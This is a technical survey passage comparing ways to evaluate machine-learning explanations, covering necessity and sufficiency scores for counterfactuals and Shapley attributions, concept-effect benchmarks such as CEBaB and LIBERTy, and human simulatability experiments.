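Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. However, their tests are stricter than the definitions of α and β. If a is locked in the three-feature classifier, the generator can still flip the output by setting b and c to 0, so the measured sufficiency of a is 0 even though β is 3/4. The generator needs only one combination of the other features that flips the output, whereas β depends on how many combinations do. On German-Credit, the generator could change 19 other features, so it would probably have flipped the output whichever feature was locked. Locking the top three features together is a fairer test, and sufficiency stayed similarly low.

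The necessity test also has a ceiling, set by how many other values a feature can take. A loan grade with seven levels has only six alternatives, so it can't produce eight different counterfactuals, and a yes-or-no feature can produce only one. A weak generator also makes features look more sufficient than they are. On LendingClub, the Wachter method often failed to find several different counterfactuals while the top feature was held fixed, and these failures counted as evidence of sufficiency.

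### Importance scores from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also be converted into attributions. Mothilal and colleagues score each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. In the three-feature classifier, each feature appears in one of the two minimal counterfactuals, so all three score 1/2, whereas feature a ranks first under both removal and Shapley values.

Scoring a feature by how often counterfactuals change it ignores the size of the changes. Suppose a model outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, for features between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1). The output flips if x₁ falls by slightly more than 0.11 or x₂ by slightly more than 0.5. DiCE's counterfactuals changed both features almost every time, so x₁ scored 0.975 and x₂ scored 0.967. LIME gave them 0.34 and 0.07. SHAP gave them 1 and 0 with the median input as its reference, and 0.69 and 0.28 with the training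 data.

On German-Credit, DiCE's top two features in 98% of cases were the number of existing loans and the number of dependents, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. DiCE's average scores had a correlation below 0.25 with those of LIME or SHAP, and with many counterfactuals the correlation could be negative. Some of this disagreement is probably because DiCE is designed to produce diverse counterfactuals, which favors changing features it hasn't changed yet. The Wachter method, which doesn't favor diversity, agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE.

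The differences were larger for a neural network that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. It used 222 features: 13 from triage, nine demographic details and 200 yes-or-no entries for the patient's complaints. DiCE ranked the triage features highest, LIME ranked the complaints highest, and SHAP ranked the demographic details highest. The LIME and SHAP results were almost uncorrelated. An auditor who saw only LIME's ranking might conclude that race and gender hardly mattered, while the other two rankings would give the auditor reason to question the model's fairness.

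The experimental setup may explain part of this. Because SHAP is slow with a large reference set, Mothilal and colleagues used the median patient as the reference, which they acknowledge may have put SHAP at a disadvantage. The median patient presumably has few of the 200 complaints. Any patient who also lacks a complaint matches the reference and gets a score of 0 for it. SHAP did give many complaints scores near 0.

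In the necessity test, LIME's third-ranked feature unexpectedly produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. In about 26% of cases, this third feature was the severity level the triage nurse assigned. Severity has more possible values than a yes-or-no complaint, so it can produce more distinct counterfactuals, which may explain some of the gap.

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, later worked out when counting changes gives the same result as Shapley values. They made two adjustments:

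- They divided the credit for each counterfactual equally among the features it changes. In the classifier, this gives (1, 0, 0) for the first counterfactual and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for the second, with an average of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).
- They used counterfactuals as SHAP's reference, an idea from *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), and applied SHAP to the model's final decision instead of its underlying score. For the classifier, this also gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

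They prove that the two results match when the counterfactuals contain no superfluous changes. Undoing any one change then restores the original output, so all the changed features play the same role and Shapley values divide the credit equally.

Real generators don't always meet this condition, because they may change extra features to make a counterfactual more realistic. In one example from Albini and colleagues, a model requires x₁ and also requires either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄. A counterfactual changes these four features and x₅, which the model never uses. Counting gives all five a score of 1/5. The adjusted SHAP gives x₁ through x₅ scores of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, respectively.

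### Corrections to the causal definitions

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) dispute how Mothilal and colleagues used Halpern's theory, identifying three departures from it.

The first concerns actual causes. Halpern's definition lets us hold other features fixed only at their actual values. When a = b = c = 1, we therefore can't set c to 0 to show that b matters, so b = 1 alone isn't an actual cause. The actual causes are a = 1 and the pair b = c = 1, which are exactly the features in the two minimal counterfactuals. Chockler and Halpern call this departure an apparent oversight and think it does little harm, because the analysis concentrates on but-for causes.

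The second departure has more effect on the scores. Mothilal and colleagues require that some part of the explanation be a cause by itself, whereas Halpern requires only that some part belong to a cause, which may include features the explanation doesn't name. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with an election in which three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. A's vote alone explains the victory under Halpern's definition, but the stricter definition requires all three votes. If every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, A's vote has a β of 1. Its α is 1 under Halpern's definition, but its but-for α is only 1/4, because when A votes, that vote is decisive only if both of the others abstain.

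Photographs often have this structure. A cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. A low necessity score can therefore mean that several sets of features were each enough for the label. Chockler and Halpern also prove that any explanation that passes the stricter test meets Halpern's definition too, so the original scores err in only one direction.

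In a third departure, Mothilal and colleagues count over all possible inputs. If a scan classifier nearly always outputs "no tumor", a single irrelevant pixel can have a β close to 1. Chockler and Halpern would count only scans from patients with suspected tumors, and would require scores very close to 1.

Both papers mostly assume that changing one feature doesn't change the others. Chockler and Halpern describe two linked pixels, where the second stays off while the first is lit. The classifier outputs "active" if either is lit. Switching off the first pixel lights the second, so the output doesn't change and a but-for test finds no cause, even though the first pixel produced the output. Chockler and Halpern know of no current explanation method that handles such links.

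More recent work has extended the two scores to other explanations. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses them to test LIME and SHAP in prospect risking, which estimates a drilling site's chance of success. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) scores a whole region of inputs. Its necessity score measures how often the output leaves a chosen range when the selected features are forced outside the region. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies the scores to features that language models cite when they explain a decision in words. It also scores the features that the model left out, which can reveal a stronger reason among them.

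### The exact link between sufficient sets and minimal changes

Minimal sufficient sets and minimal changes can be compared without converting them into scores, because a complete list of one determines a complete list of the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A minimal sufficient set is a set of features that guarantees the output, and a minimal change is a set of features that can flip it, where no feature can be removed from either set without losing that property.

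The classifier's minimal sufficient sets at a = b = c = 1 are {a, b} and {a, c}, and its minimal changes are {a} and {b, c}. Each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, which are the sets that share at least one feature with every set in the other list and have no superfluous features. A set that shares a feature with both {a} and {b, c} has to include a and either b or c, so the minimal ones are {a, b} and {a, c}. A set that shares a feature with both {a, b} and {a, c} has to include either a or both b and c, so the minimal ones are {a} and {b, c}.

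This holds because if a set of fixed features missed some minimal change completely, all the features in that change would be free to vary and could flip the output, so the fixed set would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a fixed set isn't sufficient, some change to the other features flips the output, and that change contains a minimal one that the fixed set misses. The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faults.

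It follows that changing one feature can flip the output by itself exactly when that feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set, as a does. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that it also follows that a feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal change. Complete lists of the two types of explanation therefore always contain the same relevant features. A single counterfactual provides much less information. If we know only that changing a flips the output, we can conclude that every sufficient set includes a, but not which other features each set needs.

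Complete lists can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for tree-based models on six data sets. On German Credit, the average applicant had 59.2 minimal sufficient sets and 66.8 minimal changes, compared with 1.8 and 2.0 on a lending data set. With dozens of ways to flip an output, it isn't surprising that fixing one feature, or even three, rarely prevented DiCE from finding a counterfactual on German Credit. The minimal changes tended to contain fewer features than the sufficient sets, which may make them easier to read.

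Ignatiev and colleagues also measured how much SHAP attributions, which the theorem doesn't cover, overlapped with minimal changes in a model that distinguished real handwritten digits from generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest changes, which together involved about 60 of the image's 784 pixels, and compared them with the same number of pixels that SHAP ranked highest. On average, 40% matched, versus about 8% expected by chance. Some pixels at the edge of the image could each flip the decision when changed alone, apparently because the generated digits often had gray pixels there.

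Later papers made the link more useful for computation. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm for listing all the minimal changes for a decision tree, which isn't possible for sufficient sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses minimal changes to find small sufficient sets for neural networks. Converting one list into the other is NP-hard in general, though modern solvers can often do it. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) uses the link to list both minimal changes and sufficient sets, and *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends the link to explanations that allow a range of values for each feature, such as an income between $40,000 and $50,000.

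The link has three limits. First, it covers only the question "Why not some other output?" The theorem doesn't apply if a model has several classes and someone asks why it labeled a photograph "sports car" rather than specifically "convertible".

Second, a minimal change lists features without their new values, so one set of features can stand for many counterfactuals. Methods that do specify values have further problems. Amgoud and Cooper divide their five types of counterfactual into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous when features have many possible values.

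Third, the guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other features, which is rarely possible to check on images. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if the network gives the original label when a filler replaces all the others. They found a small set that passed this test for a photograph of a ladybug, but restoring a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Replacing the pixels still hidden at that point therefore changes the label, even though none of them belong to the supposedly sufficient set. A true guarantee would rule this out, so the exact link does not hold when evaluators test sufficiency with a single filler.

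### Scoring any explanation by its outputs

Necessity and sufficiency as defined so far apply only to explanations that name features. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two scores intended for any type. Let f(x) be the model's output, e(x) the explanation that a method gives for it, and x′ another input drawn at random from the population of interest:

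consistency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ )

Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same output. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same output, even if the method explained that input differently. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the whole method.

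Suppose a method explains every output of 1 from the three-feature classifier with "a = 1". For the input a = 1, b = c = 0, where the output is 0, it gives the explanation "b = 0 and c = 0". The consistency of "a = 1" is 1, because every input that receives this explanation has output 1. Its sufficiency is only 3/4, because "a = 1" is true of four inputs and only three of them have output 1.

This sufficiency equals β in the example, but the two can differ because Dasgupta and colleagues compare inputs that occur in the population, whereas β involves setting features to chosen values. The earlier model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and its data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The explanation "x₂ = 1" has a sufficiency of 1 under their definition, but β is 1/2 if an evaluator sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ separately. Like AXE, their sufficiency rewards any feature that predicts the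 output, while β rewards only features that affect it.

Rules fit the framework best, because anyone can check whether a rule applies to an input. Feature scores fit badly, because a list of LIME or SHAP scores doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to, so Dasgupta and colleagues assess only the consistency of these scores. SHAP is perfectly consistent: its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. But a method that assigned the whole total to the first feature would also be perfectly consistent, regardless of which features the model used. LIME and plain gradients can both give the same explanation for different outputs. A plain gradient lacks the constant needed to recover the output.

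Counterfactuals fit these measures badly for a different reason. In a model with two classes, any two inputs with the same valid counterfactual have the same output, because both outputs must differ from the counterfactual's, so consistency is automatically 1. To measure sufficiency, Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the nearest counterfactual as a claim that every closer input has the original output. That claim is true by definition if the counterfactual is the nearest, so the score can detect a poor search but doesn't measure whether the proposed change is informative. Explanations that cite similar past cases have a related problem, because someone has to decide how similar an input must be for a case to apply to it.

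Estimating consistency or sufficiency requires explanations that repeat or apply to several inputs. Detailed explanations rarely do, so a low estimate can result from either detail or unfaithfulness. On the Adult income data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, although its true value is 1, because almost no two people had identical SHAP scores. Rounding the scores raised the estimate to 0.11, and coarser rounding raised it to 0.95. In a test on film reviews, highlighting every word scored 0 on both measures, although both true values are 1, while highlighting only the first word scored 0.37 for consistency and 0.48 for sufficiency.

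The ranking of methods also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors, which returns rules, had the highest consistency in one group, and SHAP had the highest in the other.

### When the scale favors one type

Every conversion discards information. Reducing "raise income by $5,000" to "income" loses the amount, and converting an attribution loses the signs and sizes of its scores. What remains may suit one type of explanation better than the other.

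Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has both a steady job and a good income, or both savings and a guarantor. An applicant has all four. One explanation is that the job and the income were enough for approval. Another is that the model would have refused an applicant with neither a steady job nor savings. Both explanations are true, and each names two features, neither of which can be dropped. The table shows how necessary each pair is for this applicant, and how sufficient it is when a coin toss decides each of the other two features.

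| Named features | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| job and income | 0 | 1 |
| job and savings | 1 | 3/4 |

If only necessity were measured, the first explanation would get the worst possible score, because savings and a guarantor would still secure approval without the job or the income. A necessity benchmark therefore favors counterfactual methods, which look for necessary features, while a sufficiency benchmark favors methods that look for features that guarantee the outcome. Mothilal and colleagues' experiments also risk favoring one method, because they compared DiCE with LIME and SHAP and also used it to judge them.

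A natural response is to report both scores, so that readers of the table can see the bias and that each explanation does well at what it claims. Mothilal and colleagues go further and argue that a good explanation should ideally score high on both. In the loan example, no pair of features scores 1 on both. The job, income and savings together do, but the savings are not needed to guarantee the outcome, and the income is not needed to change it.

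Combining the two scores hides the bias again. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which deals with data recorded over time, defines a joint score as the probability that keeping only the named parts preserves the output and removing them changes it. In the loan example, this score is 0 for job and income and 3/4 for job and savings. The paper's separate sufficiency score counts only cases in which removing the named parts changes the output. Job and income have no such cases, so their score is undefined, even though together they guarantee approval.

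Reporting both scores can't correct an arbitrary conversion. In the loan decision, each of the four features has a Shapley value of 1/4 relative to an applicant who has none of them, so an evaluator who needs the top two has to break the tie. If the evaluator chooses job and income, the attribution gets a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the evaluator chooses job and savings, the same attribution gets a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 3/4.

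## Experiments in which the true effect is known

An evaluator can compare explanation methods without converting their explanations into lists of features, by measuring one quantity directly on the model and checking each method's estimate against it. For models that read text, researchers have measured how the output changes when one concept in the text changes, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. This measured change is the *reference effect* against which each explanation is scored.

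### The effect of changing a concept

Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x in which the concept C has the value c. The individual causal concept effect is how far the output for this text would move if C had the value c′ instead:

individual effect = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), ε ] − f(x)

Here ε stands for everything else that shaped the text, such as the writer and the occasion. The average causal concept effect covers the whole population of texts:

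average effect = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

The notation "do" means setting the concept to a value, rather than selecting texts that already have that value. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticize it would attribute part of the service's effect to the food.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." An edit that changes the food from good to bad makes the lobster terrible but keeps the decor excellent and the waiter rude. If a model predicts 4 stars for the original review and 2 for the edited one, the individual effect is −2 stars. If the same change moves the predictions for two other reviews by −1 and 0 stars, the estimated average effect is (−2 − 1 + 0)/3 = −1 star.

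In this research, a counterfactual is a text in which one chosen concept has changed. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't have to change the model's output.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise), which brought the total to 15,089 texts. For a sentiment model based on the language model BERT, changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

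They then tested several published explanation methods against a simple matching baseline. The baseline uses the model's output for another real review that appears to have the desired concept values, instead of editing the original review. In the main comparison, it came first or tied for first on all three measures of error. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline was given the concept's new value and several of the other methods were not.

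In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with a language model that rewrote the review. The average error on CEBaB was between 0.28 and 0.32, depending on how they trained or prompted the language model, compared with 0.58 for the simple baseline and 0.52 for the best matching method, which they also designed.

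### Texts generated from a causal model

The edited reviews in CEBaB are guesses about what the same diner would have written after a different meal. To remove the guesswork, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates both versions of every text from a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each concept from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise.

In their data on workplace violence, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender and race:

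department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

A program rounds the result to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. For an African American man, gender is 1 and race is 0. If the noise is 0.8, the sum is 1.7 and he works in psychiatry. The program creates the counterfactual in which this nurse is a woman by keeping the noise at 0.8 and setting gender to 0. The sum falls to 1.2, so she works in intensive care. One published pair of interviews makes this switch.

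GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, a *persona* (a few facts about the person) and a *template* (an outline of the text). Both versions use the same persona and template. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, which removes random word choice, so that the two texts don't differ by chance. The individual effect is the explained model's output for the second text minus its output for the first.

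| Data set | Text | What the model predicts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no violence, verbal or physical | seven, including gender, race and department |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | seven symptoms |
| CV screening | personal statement | one of three levels of quality | eight, including gender, education and experience |

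The texts average 311 to 351 words, and each data set has 932 to 1,317 test pairs. Toker and colleagues adapted the causal model for workplace violence from a study of nurses in Minnesota and based the other two on medical and labor statistics. In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, but in the other two data sets the concepts determine the label.

### Eight methods from four families

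Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained three of them (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5) on the generated data, and gave the other two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) only instructions. They compare eight explanation methods:

- *Generated counterfactuals* (one method). Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text to change the concept. The prompt lists the concepts that must stay the same and those that the change might affect, but not the equations that link them.
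- *Matching* (five methods). The method finds the three most similar texts that have the concept's new value and averages the model's outputs for them. Two versions compare predicted concept values. The other three compare numerical representations of the whole text, taken from a general sentence model, from DeBERTa, or from a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the label.
- *Concept erasure* (one method, LEACE). It removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the model's internal representation, then records how the output changes.
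- *Concept attribution* (one method, ConceptSHAP). It finds a direction for each concept in the model's internal representation and uses Shapley values to divide the model's predictive performance among the concepts.

Erasure and attribution require access to a model's internals, so Toker and colleagues applied them only to the three models they had trained. They used erasure only on the disease data, because a symptom can be absent, whereas every nurse has an age.

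### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Each effect is a list of changes, one per class. Suppose that changing a nurse's gender changes the predicted probabilities of no violence, verbal violence and physical violence by r = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), and a method estimates m = (−0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The *error distance* is the average of three measures from CEBaB:

- the cosine distance, 1 − (r · m)/(‖r‖‖m‖), which compares only the directions of r and m and is 0 here
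- the Euclidean distance, ‖r − m‖, which is 0.37
- the difference in length, | ‖r‖ − ‖m‖ |, which is also 0.37

The average error is 0.25, where 0 would be perfect. This error is substantial even though the method's only fault is that every number is twice as large as it should be.

*Order-faithfulness* ignores such differences in scale. Gat and colleagues introduced it as a condition on average effects: a method should rank one concept change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turned this into a score for individual texts. For two concept changes with reference effects r₁ and r₂ and estimates m₁ and m₂,

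order-faithfulness = share of classes in which r₁ − r₂ and m₁ − m₂ have the same sign

Suppose r₁ is the gender effect above and r₂ is the effect of a change in age, (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The difference r₁ − r₂ is (−0.2, 0.05, 0.15). If the method estimates both effects at twice their true size, the difference between its estimates is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). All three signs match, so the score is 1.

A ranking score can be used for methods whose numbers are not on the scale of the model's output. A ConceptSHAP score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a probability changes by 0.4, but it can still show that one concept matters more than another. But a method can rank effects correctly while getting their direction wrong. If two changes raise a probability by 0.3 and 0.1, estimates of −0.1 and −0.3 preserve the order, although both have the wrong sign.

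### Matching came first

The averages below cover all five models and all three data sets, except for erasure.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
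| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease data, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Without ties, ordering the effects at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5, so generated counterfactuals and erasure did no better than chance on average. The bottom two rows cover different tests, which exaggerates the difference between them. For the same three models on the disease data, generated counterfactuals averaged 0.59 and 0.47, close to erasure, while fine-tuned matching averaged 0.29 and 0.79.

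How far fine-tuned matching outperforms other methods depends on the model being explained. It did best on DeBERTa (0.16 and 0.88), which is unsurprising because it measures similarity with another DeBERTa trained for the same task. On GPT-4o, it scored only slightly better (0.48 and 0.70) than matching on concept probabilities (0.52 and 0.68). On Llama, its average error was 0.41, compared with 0.42 for the general sentence model. Someone explaining a commercial language model might therefore gain little from fine-tuning.

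Toker and colleagues scored concept attribution only as a global explanation, which ranks concepts by their importance across a whole data set. They computed a concept's true importance from the sizes of its average effects and measured the share of concept pairs that each method put in the right order. ConceptSHAP got 44% of pairs right on workplace violence, 33% on diseases and 45% on CVs. For the same three models, fine-tuned matching got 92%, 86% and 85%. ConceptSHAP may have done poorly partly because it measures a concept's share of predictive performance, which need not match how much the output changes when the concept changes.

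The reference effects also show how much a model responds to each concept, without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities after each concept change. In CV screening, the total for GPT-4o was 0.21 for gender and 0.68 for education. They conclude that some language models respond little to demographic concepts, possibly because of training against bias. The workplace-violence data don't fit this conclusion well, because GPT-4o's total for race there was 0.72, the highest of the five models.

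### Why the ranking reversed

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had little more than half the error of the best matching method, but on LIBERTy they did worse than all five matching methods. Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart worked on both papers, so the LIBERTy result counts against a method they had helped to promote.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's human-edited references. When people change what a review says about the food, they usually alter a few words and leave the rest, and a language model does much the same. Its output resembles the reference, so a method may score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors rather than by estimating causal effects accurately. LIBERTy's references and the texts that the matching methods search both come from the causal model.

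Human editing can't be the whole reason, because generated counterfactuals also did better on a benchmark where GPT-4 made the reference edits. Gat and colleagues built this benchmark from tweets, and GPT-4 changed the apparent age, gender or job of the writer. Generated counterfactuals had an average error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matching method, although matching had to search among tweets on other subjects. In both earlier benchmarks, a human or GPT-4 made the reference by editing an existing text, whereas in LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes the second text from scratch.

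LIBERTy also differs from both in letting one concept change another. An editing model has no information showing that a female nurse would have worked in intensive care. Gat and colleagues had already warned that language models may get such knock-on changes wrong. But these changes don't seem to be the main problem, because generated counterfactuals did worst on the disease data, where only two of the seven symptoms influence another. Their error there was 0.67 and their order-faithfulness was 0.36. For Llama, the order-faithfulness was only 0.10, which is lower than random guessing would produce. Many ties or a systematic reversal could explain the low score, but Toker and colleagues don't discuss the cause.

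The choice of prompt had a small effect at most. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs and describe the one they adopted as the best, but it ranked third on both scores in their own results. The best prompt had an error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the adopted one and 0.28 for fine-tuned matching on the same models and data. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already outdated when the paper appeared, and a newer model might edit better, though it still wouldn't have access to the equations.

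The success of fine-tuned matching also needs an explanation. Gat and colleagues had tested a similar method on CEBaB, using a sentence model fine-tuned to predict the star rating. With a single match, its average error was 0.66, the same as for a randomly chosen review. Human-edited references could explain why generated counterfactuals did well on CEBaB, but not why this kind of matching performed at chance level there and later ranked first.

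Gat and colleagues had also proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while methods that use only observed data can fail. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals get the right prediction on average. The low scores on LIBERTy suggest that a language model's edits often don't meet that assumption.

LIBERTy changed the references, the links between concepts and the length of the texts at once, so we can't tell from the two benchmarks which change mattered most. A more direct test would score the same methods against both human edits of LIBERTy's original texts and the generated counterfactuals.

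### What the reference effects depend on

LIBERTy's texts are synthetic and unusually explicit, because GPT-4o was prompted to state every concept. One applicant writes of "my medium socioeconomic background", a phrase few real applicants would use. This explicitness probably helps methods that have to identify concepts from the text, and the classifiers used for this were right 90% to 96% of the time. Thirteen annotators found the texts fluent and most of the pairs plausible, but they could identify only 84.7% of the concept values in the CVs, which matters because a model can't respond to a concept that the text leaves out.

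Writing each text from scratch can also change more than the chosen concept. The two statements for that applicant are meant to differ only in socioeconomic status, which changes from low to medium, but the second also says she has "embraced opportunities to lead teams". If a screening model prefers team leaders, the reference effect of socioeconomic status includes the effect of this phrase. That is correct by the benchmark's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts, but an auditor would probably call the phrase's effect an accident of wording.

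The researchers also chose the causal models themselves. They argue that this doesn't matter, because an explanation should be faithful to the AI model and not to the world. That answers the objection that nurses' careers don't follow these equations, but the reference effect still depends on them. Suppose an AI model gives the male psychiatric nurse a 70% risk of physical violence, a female psychiatric nurse 60% and a female intensive-care nurse 40%. If the causal model includes a link from gender to department, changing the nurse's gender also changes the department, and the effect is −30 percentage points. Without the link, the effect is −10, even though the AI model is the same. An auditor who wants to know whether the AI model treats men and women in the same job differently needs the second number, and a method that estimates it well would score badly against the first.

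The common quantity is also specific to one question, how far the output would move if a single concept were different. Like any shared metric, it favors the methods designed for it. The three-feature classifier, which outputs 1 when a and at least one of b and c are 1, illustrates this. If its features are treated as concepts that don't influence each other, then starting from a = b = c = 1, setting a, b and c to 0 one at a time has reference effects of −1, 0 and 0. One-at-a-time removal reproduces these effects exactly. The Shapley values, read as drops of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, differ from all three, but they put the effects in the right order and so score perfectly on order-faithfulness. The counterfactual explanation "set both b and c to 0" is just as true of the classifier, but it gets no score because the benchmark intervenes on only one concept at a time.

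## Experiments with human readers

People can use explanations of any form, including a counterfactual that changes several features at once, so researchers can compare explanations without converting them into a common form. They can show people different explanations of one model, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the share of correct answers for each explanation. The result also depends on the people, the display and the questions.

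### What researchers ask readers to do

Studies with human readers measure four different things:

- *Forward simulation*: the reader sees a new input and predicts the model's output.
- *Counterfactual simulation*: the reader sees an input, the model's output and a changed version of the input, and predicts the output for the changed version.
- *Decision quality*: the reader makes a decision with the model's help, such as whether to grant a loan, and researchers check it against the right answer.
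- *Stated preference*: the reader rates explanations or picks the better of two.

Forward and counterfactual simulation both measure simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's outputs. Uplift is how much higher a reader scores with the explanation than the same reader scores without it.

Even within one kind of test, which explanation helps readers more can depend on the questions. For the three-feature classifier at a = b = c = 1, one reader might get the attribution (1, 0, 0) and another the counterfactual "set b and c to 0". If researchers ask what happens when a goes to 0, the first reader correctly predicts that the output flips, and the second has to guess. If they ask what happens when b and c both go to 0, the second reader knows the answer, while the first will probably wrongly predict no change.

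### Testing people before and after they see explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) wanted to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. Each worked with one explanation method and one of two tasks. In one task, a neural network labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and in the other, it predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. After excluding three people and testing ten others a second time with a new method and task, they had 2,166 answers.

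The five methods covered several query classes:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the model would very probably return the same output.
- Decision boundary showed the edits that lead from the input to a nearby version with the opposite output, which is a counterfactual explanation.
- Prototype showed a similar case and the features that mattered most for the similarity.
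- Composite combined the other four.

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They studied the first 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, readers predicted the model's outputs for altered versions of up to 32 inputs, first without explanations and then with an explanation of the model's output for each original input.

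Three precautions made the results easier to interpret. In the forward test, participants never saw explanations of the test inputs, because LIME's display includes a predicted probability that would reveal the answer. The model was right on only half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question, since a narrow rule can look accurate if people use it only where it applies.

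Before seeing explanations, participants answered correctly about 71% of the time on census data and 63% on reviews. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns group the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Census data | Movie reviews | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
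| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on census data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Both results are fragile, because about one in 20 such tests would be significant by chance even if no method had any effect. Neither result meets the threshold of p < 0.01 that a standard correction for comparing five methods would require. The intervals within each column all overlap, so the study gives little basis for ranking the methods. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because the intervals are wide.

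One example from these experiments shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The model labeled a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this label. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words also changed. The new output was negative, but the rule couldn't help readers predict this because it gave a sufficient condition for the positive label, not a necessary one. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, which wrongly suggested that the output would stay the same. After participants saw explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers about the new output were right.

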